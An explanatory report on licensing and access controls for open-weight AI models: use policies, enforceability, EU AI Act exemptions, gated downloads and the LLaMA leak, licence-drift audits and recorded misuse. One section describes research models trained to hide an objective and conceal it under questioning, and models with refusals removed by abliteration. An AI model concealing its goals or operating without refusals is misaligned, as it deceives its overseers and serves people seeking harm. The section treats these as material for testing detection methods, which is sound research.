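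Chae and colleagues looked only at the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive licences and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy mentioned in their documentation or licence. Chae and colleagues included the 75 models without an explicit licence in their total, so the closeness of the first figure to McDuff and colleagues' 61.5% is a coincidence. Among the 425 models with an explicit licence, about 72% had a permissive one and 25% had a use policy. Use policies seem to be about twice as common among popular models as among all licensed models, though the two research teams defined their categories slightly differently. A few large developers, including Meta and Google, account for many of the policies.

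Chae and colleagues argue that a use policy and a permissive licence contradict each other. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the top 500, and most have an Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy on its website but doesn't mention it in the models' documentation. Apache 2.0 gives users broad and unconditional rights without requiring them to accept anything. When they pass the work on, they must meet only a fixed list of conditions, which doesn't include a use policy. Somebody who complies with Apache 2.0 could therefore ignore Alibaba's policy and still have a valid licence.

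Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0 for models and attaching the use policy to it as part of the agreement. This would remove the contradiction, but the result would no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition. It would also add another custom licence when, as they note, there are already too many. A developer who wants binding restrictions still has to put them in the licence. If the developer chooses Apache 2.0, a separate policy is best treated as advice.

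### Ai2's attempt to rely on public naming

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, tried to design licences that would be enforced mainly through community norms, with lawsuits in a supporting role (Dumas, Nam and colleagues, *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*).

Under the scheme, Ai2 staff from law, ethics and research rated each model or dataset as low, medium or high risk, considering harms such as toxic output, misinformation and malicious use. Others could share a low-risk model or dataset and anything they made from it. If the risk was medium, they could share only what they made from it, and if the risk was high, they could share neither. A list of forbidden uses applied at every level, and anyone who shared something had to bind the next user to it.

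Two features were unusual. Before releasing anything based on Ai2's work, developers were supposed to publish a short report on its intended use and how they had made it. If a user broke the use restrictions and did not resolve the matter within 30 days, Ai2 could name that user publicly on its website. Naming a user is cheaper than suing and does not require a court to resolve unsettled law. But Ai2 first had to find out about the violation, and the threat would worry only people with a reputation to protect.

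Ai2 first used a medium-risk ImpACT licence in August 2023, for Dolma, a collection of text for training language models. Under the licence, any model trained on even part of Dolma was a derivative, so the use restrictions applied to the model and every application built on it. Users soon ran into difficulties. One asked, in *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, whether Ai2 could lawfully put Wikipedia's text under these terms, since Wikipedia's copyleft licences require people to share the text under the same conditions.

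In April 2024, Ai2 replaced Dolma's licence with ODC-By, a permissive licence for data. It explained in *Making a switch* (2024) that researchers were using Dolma in ways it had not expected, such as training multilingual models or working out what data closed models had learned from, and had said they needed a more flexible licence to do so. Ai2 did not mention any violations or any users it had named. Within eight months, it had become clear that the original licence hindered honest researchers, while any benefit was much harder to see.

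Ai2 had planned to use the ImpACT licences for its OLMo language models too, but it released the first of them in February 2024 with all the code and weights under Apache 2.0, as *OLMo* (2024) states. At the launch, the newsletter Interconnects listed the models under Apache 2.0 and the data still under ImpACT, so McDuff and colleagues were wrong to write that Dolma's new licence made the models' licence possible. Ai2 owned the rights in both licences, so it did not need its own permission. It appears not to have explained the models' licence separately, though the reasons it gave for Dolma would also apply to them.

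Ai2 kept some restrictions in its *Responsible use guidelines* (June 2024), which apply to its models and describe them as intended for research and education. It thus paired a permissive licence with a separate document about use, a combination that Chae and colleagues criticise.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Henderson and Lemley reported in December 2024 that, as far as they knew, no developer had gone to court to enforce its restrictions on harmful use. Developers had had plenty of opportunities. Many people used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the terms of its licence would forbid, and nobody sued them for breaking the licence. Henderson and Lemley thought cost was only part of the explanation, because some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. They argued that under American law the developers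 might well lose such a case.

The first difficulty is that copyright may not protect model weights. A software licence works because the developer owns the copyright in the code, so copying it without permission is illegal. Copyright protects works by human authors, and it does not protect functional things such as methods and procedures. Weights may be excluded on both grounds, because an automated training process produces them and they serve as instructions for turning an input into an output. If nobody owns the copyright in the weights, people may not need the developer's permission to copy them.

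Henderson and Lemley consider several ways round this and find each weak. A developer might claim that the weights are a database of its training data, but it usually doesn't own that data. It might point out that models sometimes memorise protected text, but AI companies argue in court that this is rare. The program that runs the model is ordinary software, but other people can usually write a replacement.

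In 2026, Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, and they thought protection unlikely. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The applicant in that case said a machine had made the picture on its own. A model's developer could still argue that people made enough creative choices in training it.

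Even if copyright covers model weights, a developer could not use it to enforce every licence term, because American courts distinguish between conditions and covenants. A condition limits the permission to copy, so a person who breaks it is copying without permission and the developer can sue for copyright infringement. A covenant is a promise, and breaking it is only a breach of contract. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term can infringe copyright only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute the work.

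CWM's licence lets people share the model only with a copy of the agreement. This rule concerns distribution, so it looks like a condition. The ban on harassment has little to do with copying, so it is probably a covenant. If so, copyright gives weaker support to the clauses that matter most for safety than to the rule on sharing.

That leaves contract law, which does not depend on owning anything. Henderson and Lemley see three obstacles here:

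- American copyright law is federal and contract law belongs to the states. Some federal courts will not enforce a contract that forbids people to copy something copyright leaves free.
- A contract binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked "I Accept" has probably agreed, but somebody who got the file from a friend may never have seen the terms. Chae and colleagues add that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.
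- Courts may refuse to enforce terms that restrict competition, such as OpenAI's ban on training rival models with its output. Henderson and Lemley expect these to fare worse than terms about responsible use.

A developer that sued a user for breaching the licence might also recover little, because contract damages normally compensate a party to the agreement for its own loss. If a user of CWM harassed somebody, the victim would have no contract with the user, and Meta would have difficulty showing that it had lost anything.

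After LLaMA's release, Meta tried enforcement by sending copyright notices in March 2023 to get unofficial copies removed from the internet. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should ban harmful uses directly. When the San Francisco City Attorney sued websites that used altered open models to make sexual images without consent, the case rested on California's consumer protection law, and the terms of the models' licences made no difference. Legislators can also support particular licence terms. Under California's AI Transparency Act, developers must require licensees to keep the feature that marks content as AI-generated, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it.

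Defenders of use restrictions mostly accept that lawsuits are difficult and argue that the terms can work in other ways. Dumas and colleagues relied on reputation. Chae and colleagues suggest making users acknowledge the rules before they download a model, and having websites such as Hugging Face remove models that people repeatedly misuse. A website can do this whether or not a court would enforce the licence. McDuff and colleagues want better tools for detecting violations, and warn that without them people may become cynical about the licences.

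These replies are reasonable, but they depend on someone noticing the misuse and apply mainly to people who can be identified. A developer writing a licence should therefore ask for active acceptance before the download, include the forbidden uses in the agreement itself, and limit the list to conduct that most people would recognise as harmful. Even with these terms, a model is not safe to publish if its safety depends on users obeying them.

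### Research models under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the choice of licence also affects a developer's legal duties. Under the AI Act, companies and institutions that provide general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have duties that include documenting them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

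A common estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter per token of training text. For LLaMA 7B, with seven billion parameters and a trillion tokens, this comes to about 4 × 10²², below the threshold. A model with 32 billion parameters, such as CWM, would pass it after about 520 billion tokens, roughly half as many as Meta used for LLaMA 7B. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model normally takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training effort, which is far more than a project like Alpaca would use.

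The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. The second exemption ends early for most research releases, because the European Commission lists both uploading a model to a public website for download and offering it through a web chatbot as examples of placing it on the market.

The scope of the first exemption is less clear. A developer could argue that a research-only licence proves that the model's sole purpose is research. But the Commission's examples make no exception for uploads with such a licence, and a developer cannot ensure that strangers use the model only for research. A university could also argue, more easily than Meta, that its release is not a market activity, because the Act counts supplying a model as one only when it happens in the course of a commercial activity,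 whether or not the model is free.

The Commission raised its proposed threshold to 10²³ partly because the smaller models among its examples came from universities and research non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. This helps academic developers only if their models are small. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes how complex the scientific research exception is, and in January 2026 the European Commission website Interoperable Europe reported that interested parties had asked for more detailed guidance on the research exemptions.

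A separate exemption covers open-source models. Their developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and developers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group.

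A model released under a research-only or non-commercial licence does not qualify for this exemption. The European Commission lists both restrictions as disqualifying, and its sample wording, "solely for non-commercial, non-revenue generating, research purposes", closely resembles the terms for LLaMA and CWM. Offering the model free to academics while charging companies does not qualify either. Behavioural-use clauses can be acceptable if they restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, are proportionate to that risk, and do not discriminate unfairly. A ban on developing weapons would probably meet these conditions, but a ban on writing fake reviews might not.

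A developer can therefore face more paperwork for restricting a model to research than for letting companies use it freely. Lawmakers granted the exemption in return for openness, and a research-only licence is less open. But the rules also give a cautious laboratory with a model above the threshold a reason to choose a permissive licence, or one that forbids a short list of uses, over a research-only one.

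The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission can impose fines from 2 August 2026, while models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A later package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the law firm William Fry reported in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. In July 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* still gave 2 August as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

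The rules for high-risk systems matter to anyone who turns a research model into an application, such as one that screens job candidates. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, according to the law firm Freshfields.

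## Limiting who can download the weights

A developer who wants more protection than a licence gives can gate the download by requiring people to accept terms, identify themselves or wait for approval before they get the weights. This is still fairly rare. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads of popular models on Hugging Face in 2025, compared with practically none up to 2022. Two-thirds of those gated downloads only required people to accept conditions, while the rest also required them to share information about themselves.

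### What each kind of gate can check

The common gates, from the least strict to the strictest, are:

| Gate | What the developer can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| A click to accept the terms | That somebody accepted them | Who that was |
| Contact details | That the person has an account and gave an address | Whether the name is real |
| A form with automatic approval | That the person answered every question | Whether the answers are true |
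| Review by a person | Whether the answers fit together and match public information, such as publications | What the applicant will do with the weights |
| A signed agreement with an institution | That an organisation has accepted responsibility | Whether everyone there keeps the file secure |

Hugging Face provides tools for most of these measures. Its *Gated datasets* describes the standard arrangement, in which users accept the owner's terms and share their contact information. The owner can also add questions and download a list of users. The site's *Hub documentation* explains that owners can approve requests by hand or automatically, and can later remove anyone's access. A person whose access is removed can't download the model again, but any copy they already have still works.

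Even strict limits on who can download the weights depend on approved people not sharing the files or their access. Solaiman calls gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloadable models, because researchers share with colleagues and a developer cannot see when someone lends a password or forwards a file. Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, but notes that it concentrates power by letting the developer decide who may study the model.

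### Code World Model and OPT-175B

To download the weights from Meta's *Code World Model (CWM)* page on Hugging Face, people have to log in and agree to share their contact information with Meta. The licence restricts CWM to non-commercial research, but sharing contact information does not show that somebody is a researcher. The page recorded 21,411 downloads in one month, though the number of people was probably much smaller because Hugging Face's public counts include repeated and automated downloads. The licence also allows redistribution, so some users may have obtained the weights elsewhere without giving Meta their contact information.

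Meta was much stricter with OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model that it announced in May 2022 as roughly equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller versions, up to 30 billion parameters, but people had to apply for the largest. Meta limited access to that model to researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories, under a non-commercial licence. According to *GPT-Free*, a news item on the release, Meta excluded military researchers and people working with biometric or surveillance data.

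In July, Meta (2022) explained how it chose among applicants. It gave priority to people who linked to earlier publications, had an email address matching a university or industry laboratory, and described their planned research in detail. Staff checked each form by hand for consistency and accuracy before sending a download link. More than 4,500 individuals and institutions had applied, and Meta had given access to 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. These figures don't give an acceptance rate, because several applicants may have come from the same university and some were probably still waiting.

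The matching email address was the most useful of these checks because it is hard to fake. It shows that an applicant has a university mailbox, but not that the university knows about the project or will protect the weights. The criteria also gave independent researchers and new students the lowest priority. Connor Leahy, a founder of the open-model group EleutherAI, told IEEE Spectrum that the release was good for science but "falls short of truly open".

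Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the LLaMA leak of March 2023 as the first of a major technology company's proprietary model, so OPT-175B had apparently not leaked in the ten months since its release. The manual checks may have helped. But few people outside laboratories had much reason to want a copy of OPT-175B. LLaMA 7B was small enough to run on a laptop, while OPT-175B's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, far more than a home computer could run.

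### The LLaMA leak

Meta used nearly the same rules for LLaMA, including the non-commercial licence. In *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, the company told applicants they could find the form through a link in the research paper.

On Friday 3 March, a week later, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that somebody had even proposed adding the link to Meta's own code repository.

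Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still had no access while any malicious person who looked for it could get it. Many curious hobbyists could get it too, and those most likely to go without were people who felt bound by the rules, such as a university researcher waiting for Meta to reply.

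Meta also tried to remove copies. On 20 March, it sent GitHub, a code-sharing website, a copyright notice about a repository called llama-dl. Meta's agent had reviewed some of the copies other users had made of the repository and stated that most or all of them infringed too, so GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories. The owner of llama-dl filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub restored it, and Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* found no sign that Meta had taken further legal action. The torrent did not depend on GitHub, so people could still have used it during the takedown.

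On 6 June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (full letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Hawley's office, 2023). They accepted that open models can help research and competition, but argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread and appeared not to have assessed that risk. They noted that LLaMA would write a message impersonating somebody's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They asked Meta to say by 15 June how many researchers it had approved, by what criteria, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered hosting the model instead.

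Others thought the release was defensible. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models and not dramatically bigger than existing open ones. He added that releasing it had made little difference, since a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just published a better model, Falcon, with 40 billion parameters. Size was a poor guide to LLaMA's capability, because it matched or beat the much larger GPT-3 in benchmark tests. The argument from Falcon is stronger, but Falcon came out months after the leak. This suggests that secure download controls would have provided some protection by delaying public access to a model of this quality by a few months.

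Meta appears never to have published a written reply to the senators. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but told staff that the company remained committed to open science. In July, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told the Washington Post that the company "obviously" had not intended the whole model to become public (Oremus and Nix, 2023, *Meta has its own ideas about AI regulation*). He thought the experiments that followed should nevertheless give people confidence in open innovation. These answers don't cover the number of approved researchers, the criteria for choosing them or any precautions against a leak.

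Later that month, Meta (2023) released Llama 2, with weights that were free for research and commercial use. According to WUSF (2023), Clegg said that extremely powerful models might one day need to be kept "under lock and key", but that current ones fell far short of that. It is unclear how much the leak influenced the decision. The leak had shown how much outside developers could do with the model, and Meta had received more than 100,000 applications for the first LLaMA, roughly 700 a day. Staff could hardly have checked that many as carefully as they had those for OPT-175B. Meta still controls access to later Llama models, but no longer restricts them to researchers.

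Any developer that limits who can download a model's weights should answer the senators' question about a leak before release. If a model is too dangerous for the public to have, limiting downloads to hundreds of approved people is unlikely to make it safe, because any of them can publish the weights. Tests before release should therefore assume that everyone will get the weights.

### Publishing only the difference

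Stanford eventually released Alpaca's weights as a weight difference, which is what remains after subtracting each of LLaMA's weights from the matching weight in Alpaca. With invented numbers for three of the seven billion weights, the subtraction looks like this:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.415 | −0.134 | 0.057 |
| LLaMA | 0.412 | −0.130 | 0.057 |
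| Difference (published) | 0.003 | −0.004 | 0.000 |

Somebody who has LLaMA can add the first difference, 0.003, to LLaMA's first weight, 0.412, to get Alpaca's first weight, 0.415, and do the same for the rest. Somebody with only the differences cannot tell whether Alpaca's first weight is 0.415 or 0.915, and the differences do not work as a model by themselves. In the project's notes, Stanford told users to recover Alpaca by converting LLaMA's weights to Hugging Face's format, downloading the differences, and running a short program that combines the two.

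Releasing only the weight difference is a convenient way for a small team to respect another developer's access restrictions. Stanford did not have to check applications itself, because in principle only people whom Meta had approved could use the file. But LLaMA had leaked ten days before Stanford announced Alpaca, so anyone could get the original weights from the torrent. Once one person has recovered the full Alpaca weights, they can also upload them for people who have never had LLaMA. As a safety measure, the method could therefore be no stronger than Meta's restrictions on LLaMA. It still had a legal purpose, since it let Stanford share its work without distributing usable copies of Meta's model.

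### What a gate still gives

Restricting who can download the weights can be useful even if a determined person can still get them. It gives the developer a list of users and a way to contact them, discourages casual misuse, and can support requests to remove copies.

The list covers only people who registered to download the weights, under whatever names they gave. It would help a developer warn them about a serious fault or offer a corrected version, though they could ignore the message. It is less useful for tracing a leak, because everyone downloads the same file unless the developer marks each copy.

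There is little evidence that developers use these lists for safety. Meta used its OPT-175B applications to publish the totals above and a list of research topics, including protein design, translation and bias in survey interviews. This helped show what kinds of researchers wanted the model and why. For LLaMA, it published only the number of applications. There appears to be no public account of a developer using its list to warn people about a fault, withdraw access after misuse or find the source of a leak, though some may have done so privately. Anyone planning to require applications should decide who will read the list and what would make them write to the people on it, because otherwise they will collect personal information they have no plan to use.

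The evidence on whether download barriers prevent misuse is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that removing a model from websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, while motivated ones can find copies elsewhere. A gate probably works in a similar way, but it also slows down honest users. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone who had waited a long time for access to Llama 3.1 and 3.2 was advised to look for ungated copies that other people had uploaded, which a malicious user could do just as easily.

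Some honest users are refused altogether. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, posted on the page for one of Meta's image models, a user called hallowheart gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, described a non-commercial robotics project and asked what further information Meta needed. An outsider cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake. Publishing the criteria and an address for appeals would at least help applicants get mistakes corrected. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta similarly invites researchers to email a detailed request if Llama's terms of use prohibit their plans.

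The legal benefit depends on the licence. Meta could object to copies of LLaMA because it had not authorised anyone to redistribute the model. It would have much less reason to object if somebody uploaded a copy of CWM with the licence attached, since that licence allows redistribution. A developer who wants to be able to remove copies has to forbid redistribution as well as gate the original, and may still face a counter-notice like the one that got llama-dl restored.

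### Models that researchers have made worse on purpose

Gating is a more pressing question for models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Researchers need such models to test whether their methods can find a known fault. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes training a model to hide an objective. The researchers used Claude to devise ways to get the model to confess, collected the model's answers with and without an instruction to keep the objective secret, and then trained the model to prefer the answers that concealed it.

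Other researchers remove a model's refusals. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of how well this works on different open-weight models, came with altered versions that its author handled in three ways:

- Most are open to anyone, on the argument that comparable altered models were already public.
- Five based on Google's Gemma 2 are private, because Google's use policy may forbid sharing them.
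- Five based on Ai2's OLMo 2 are behind a gate with automatic approval, because the author had found no public version of that model with its refusals removed.

The author published the weights as well as the method for two reasons. Some of the models came out slightly different when rebuilt on other hardware, so people needed the original files to check the results exactly. Other researchers could also use the models as fixed targets for testing defences and detection tools.

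The case for openness rests on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of models already public. By that standard, the OLMo models most needed protection because they had no public equivalent. Yet the gate protects them very little because, as the author acknowledges, it records who asks for the weights but does not limit who can get them. If the lack of a public equivalent is a good reason for caution, it is a reason to have a person review the requests.

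*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a stricter programme for highly capable models that pass a defined danger threshold but have clear scientific value. Only researchers with verified credentials could download them. Weights can still leak under such a programme, as LLaMA's did after Meta limited access to approved researchers. A deliberately faulty model may be easier to contain if only a few dozen specialists want it, because the developer can check each of them and make agreements with their institutions.

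How strictly to limit downloads also depends on who could be harmed. A model without refusals is useful to people who want harmful answers, and a warning won't stop them. A model trained to hide an objective is more dangerous to people who use it without knowing what it is. A clear warning on the download page may be enough to protect them, as long as it stays with every copy of the model.

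## Checking whether users keep to the terms

Since a developer cannot see what people do with downloaded weights, checking whether they keep to the terms means looking at what they do in public. There are three main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licence labels on later models and software | Whether developers passed on the restrictions | What anybody does with the model or software |
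| Products that anyone can visit | A commercial or harmful service running on a restricted model | Internal tools, and products whose owners hide which model they use |
| Misuse that journalists, researchers or officials uncover | A particular breach, and sometimes who committed it | Misuse that nobody investigates or connects to a model |

Licence labels are the easiest to count because a program can read millions of them. However, McDuff and colleagues found that most models on Hugging Face have no licence label.

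### Tracing licences from data to software

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures licence drift, the loss of restrictions as people reuse data and models. It covers two steps, first when a developer trains a model on a dataset and then when a programmer writes software that uses the model.

The study began with all the dataset and model records its researchers could collect from Hugging Face up to 22 April 2025, covering 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. The first step linked models to datasets using the models' tags, which sometimes name the datasets a developer used.

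For the second step, Jewitt and colleagues took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files that contained a model's full name. They found about 1.16 million files in 136,375 repositories, or project folders. A name might appear only in a programmer's comment, so they also analysed each file's structure to look for any of about 11,000 known ways of running a model. This left 6,999 models in active use. They report 136,375 repositories both before and after this check, so it is unclear how many it removed.

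The researchers then used a scanner to identify the licences in each repository, and a table of rules to decide whether each licence was compatible with the one before it. At the first step in the chain, 17.5% of the links broke the rules. At the second, from models to software, 35.5% did (128,568 of 362,424). In nearly all of these, the model had restrictive terms and the software that used it had a permissive licence.

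Jewitt and colleagues also measured how often the next licence kept the restrictions. Only 20.7% of links from a non-commercial dataset led to a model that was also non-commercial. The table below shows the second step and how common each type of licence was among all those found in the repositories. "Machine-learning licences" are written specifically for models and often restrict how people may use them.

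| Model's licence | Software with the same type of licence | Share of all licences found in repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Machine-learning | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The last column roughly estimates how often programmers would keep the model's terms if they ignored its licence when choosing their own. For machine-learning licences, the two figures are almost the same. Programmers kept non-commercial and copyleft terms several times more often than this baseline, so some may have followed the model's licence. The difference may also arise because research groups often publish a model and its code together under one licence, in which case the programmers were only repeating their own terms.

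### What a changed label can show

Jewitt and colleagues' data support the conclusion that restrictions on models rarely appear in the licences of software that uses those models. They call this "systemic non-compliance", which is a broader claim than their data support.

A programmer might publish, under the MIT licence, a short program that downloads one of Meta's Llama models from Hugging Face and uses it to summarise documents. The MIT licence covers only the programmer's own code, so it doesn't give anybody permission to use Llama commercially. The program contains no weights, and anyone who runs it has to get Llama separately, under Meta's terms.

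Jewitt and colleagues accept that software may have its own licence, provided that the model's original terms come with it. But a programmer who distributes no part of the model may have no duty to include those terms. They also found that 81.5% of repositories using closed models through an API had permissive licences, such as MIT. Those programmers were clearly licensing their own code rather than OpenAI's models, and many of those who used open-weight models were probably also licensing only their own code.

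The 35.5% figure also depends heavily on one rule, which counts a conflict when software with a permissive licence uses a model with a machine-learning licence. Such cases made up 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts, and without them the rate would be 5.3%. Jewitt and colleagues got 3.2% when they applied the rules of the European Commission's licensing tool to the same links, and 1.1% with the rules from an earlier study. These lower figures are not necessarily more accurate, because the Commission's tool was made for ordinary software and does not cover the restrictions in machine-learning licences.

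A programmer who fails to pass on the required terms has not necessarily used the software in a forbidden way. A student, for example, can leave out a research-only notice and use the software only for coursework. Including the notice doesn't guarantee compliance either, since a company can copy it faithfully and still sell the product. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that programmers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in the second step by choosing a different licence, without changing what the software did.

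Licence drift weakens restrictions because people can follow only the terms they know about. Jewitt and colleagues found 2,620 dataset-to-model links in which a developer had trained a model on a non-commercial dataset and given the model a permissive licence. Whether the dataset's terms bind the model is legally uncertain, but a company that read only the model's licence would not know that they might apply.

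The study covers fairly popular models and public Python code, so it can't detect a company that runs a research-only model in private software. It also relies on developers' labels, some of which are wrong.

### Permissive labels without the licence

Even permissive licences such as MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and copyright notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, tested whether people do this. They use "permissive-washing" to mean labelling something as free to use without including the documents its licence requires.

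The researchers started with the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025 and kept those with at least one like, plus the models these were based on. They then looked for complete chains from a dataset to a model to an application on GitHub, leaving out applications with no GitHub stars. They also checked that each application really ran the model, which removed about 14% of the repositories their search had found. This left 124,278 chains, made up of 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications.

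In 28,724 of these chains, the dataset, the model and the application all had one of the three permissive labels. Jewitt and colleagues searched the files of everything in this group for the full licence text and for a copyright notice naming an owner:

| | Datasets (1,015) | Models (4,077) | Applications (16,408) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full licence text | 3.5% | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Copyright notice | 3.0% | 4.8% | 76.4% |
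| Both | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both documents.

The researchers then checked whether later work kept the copyright notices from the few datasets and models with complete documents. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases. Applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). Many of the applications may have called the model without redistributing it, so a missing notice does not prove a breach.

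The audit checked licence paperwork and didn't measure misuse, but it suggests a reason for licence drift. Including the MIT licence is easy and doesn't interfere with anybody's plans, so developers have no motive to leave it out. Carelessness is a better explanation than defiance, and the design of the websites probably contributes. GitHub users conventionally put a licence file in the project's main folder, while Hugging Face asks developers to enter the licence as a label in the model's description. Jewitt and colleagues found that 97.0% of the licence information on Hugging Face was in these descriptions and only 3.0% was in separate licence files.

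A developer can partly avoid this problem by putting the full licence in the same folder as the weights, so that anyone who copies the folder also copies the terms. This wouldn't stop someone who intended to break the terms, but it would help the careless majority notice them.

Both audits depended on developers disclosing what they used. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face named their training data in their records. For the rest, nobody can trace a dataset's restrictions from public records alone.

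### Military research with Llama

The clearest recorded breaches come from people who described their own work. Reuters journalists Pomfret and Pang (November 2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* on an academic paper about ChatBIT, a tool for gathering military intelligence and answering questions. Six Chinese researchers had built it by fine-tuning a Llama model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army.

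The story identifies the model as Llama 2 13B but gives its release date as February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Meta's terms for both models prohibited military use, so the work violated them whichever model was used.

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang mention no action by Meta against the researchers.

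It is unclear how much the Chinese military gained. The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone was using the tool. They had fine-tuned it on only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" and questioned whether it added any real capability. Meta had an interest in playing down the case, but the small dataset supports her point.

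Pomfret and Pang found two more examples in published papers. Researchers at a state-owned aircraft company with military ties had used Llama 2 to work on strategies for jamming enemy electronics, and another paper described using Llama to help police process data. A team that kept its work secret would not have appeared in the story, so these cases are little help in estimating how common military use was.

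According to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US government agencies use its models. The same activity can therefore be a breach for one user and permitted for another, so anyone counting breaches has to check which terms applied to each user at the time.

### Criminal services and public products

Researchers can also find misuse by looking for services that criminals advertise. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied malicious services built on language models, which people used to write harmful code, phishing emails and scam websites. In 2023, they found 14 services for sale on underground markets and forums, and 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where users can build their own chatbots.

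Most of the projects and services that Lin and colleagues studied ran on closed models. Of the 198 free projects, 196 used hosted models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model fine-tuned from LLaMA. LLaMA's research-only licence also covered models derived from it. Lin and colleagues could identify the model behind only seven of the 14 paid services. Six used OpenAI's models and one used an open-weight model based on Llama 2.

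This does not show that criminals generally preferred closed models, because Poe and FlowGPT mainly offered access to closed ones. Half of the paid services also remain unexplained, including the best known, WormGPT, which received about $28,000 in less than two months. The researchers paid for access to WormGPT but never got it.

The study does give an example of a developer's control over hosted models: three of the paid services stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024. A hosted model's developer can also study the people who misuse it. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen from a larger number because it had detailed records of their activity.

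In a later study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether products broke the licences of the models they used. They searched seven directories of AI tools, examined 188 web applications and found 52 that used "uncensored" models, meaning models without proper safeguards against harmful content. Their uses included erotic role-play, unrestricted chat, hacking and writing malicious code. These applications were built on 98 open-weight models, at least 25.5% of which were being used in breach of their licences.

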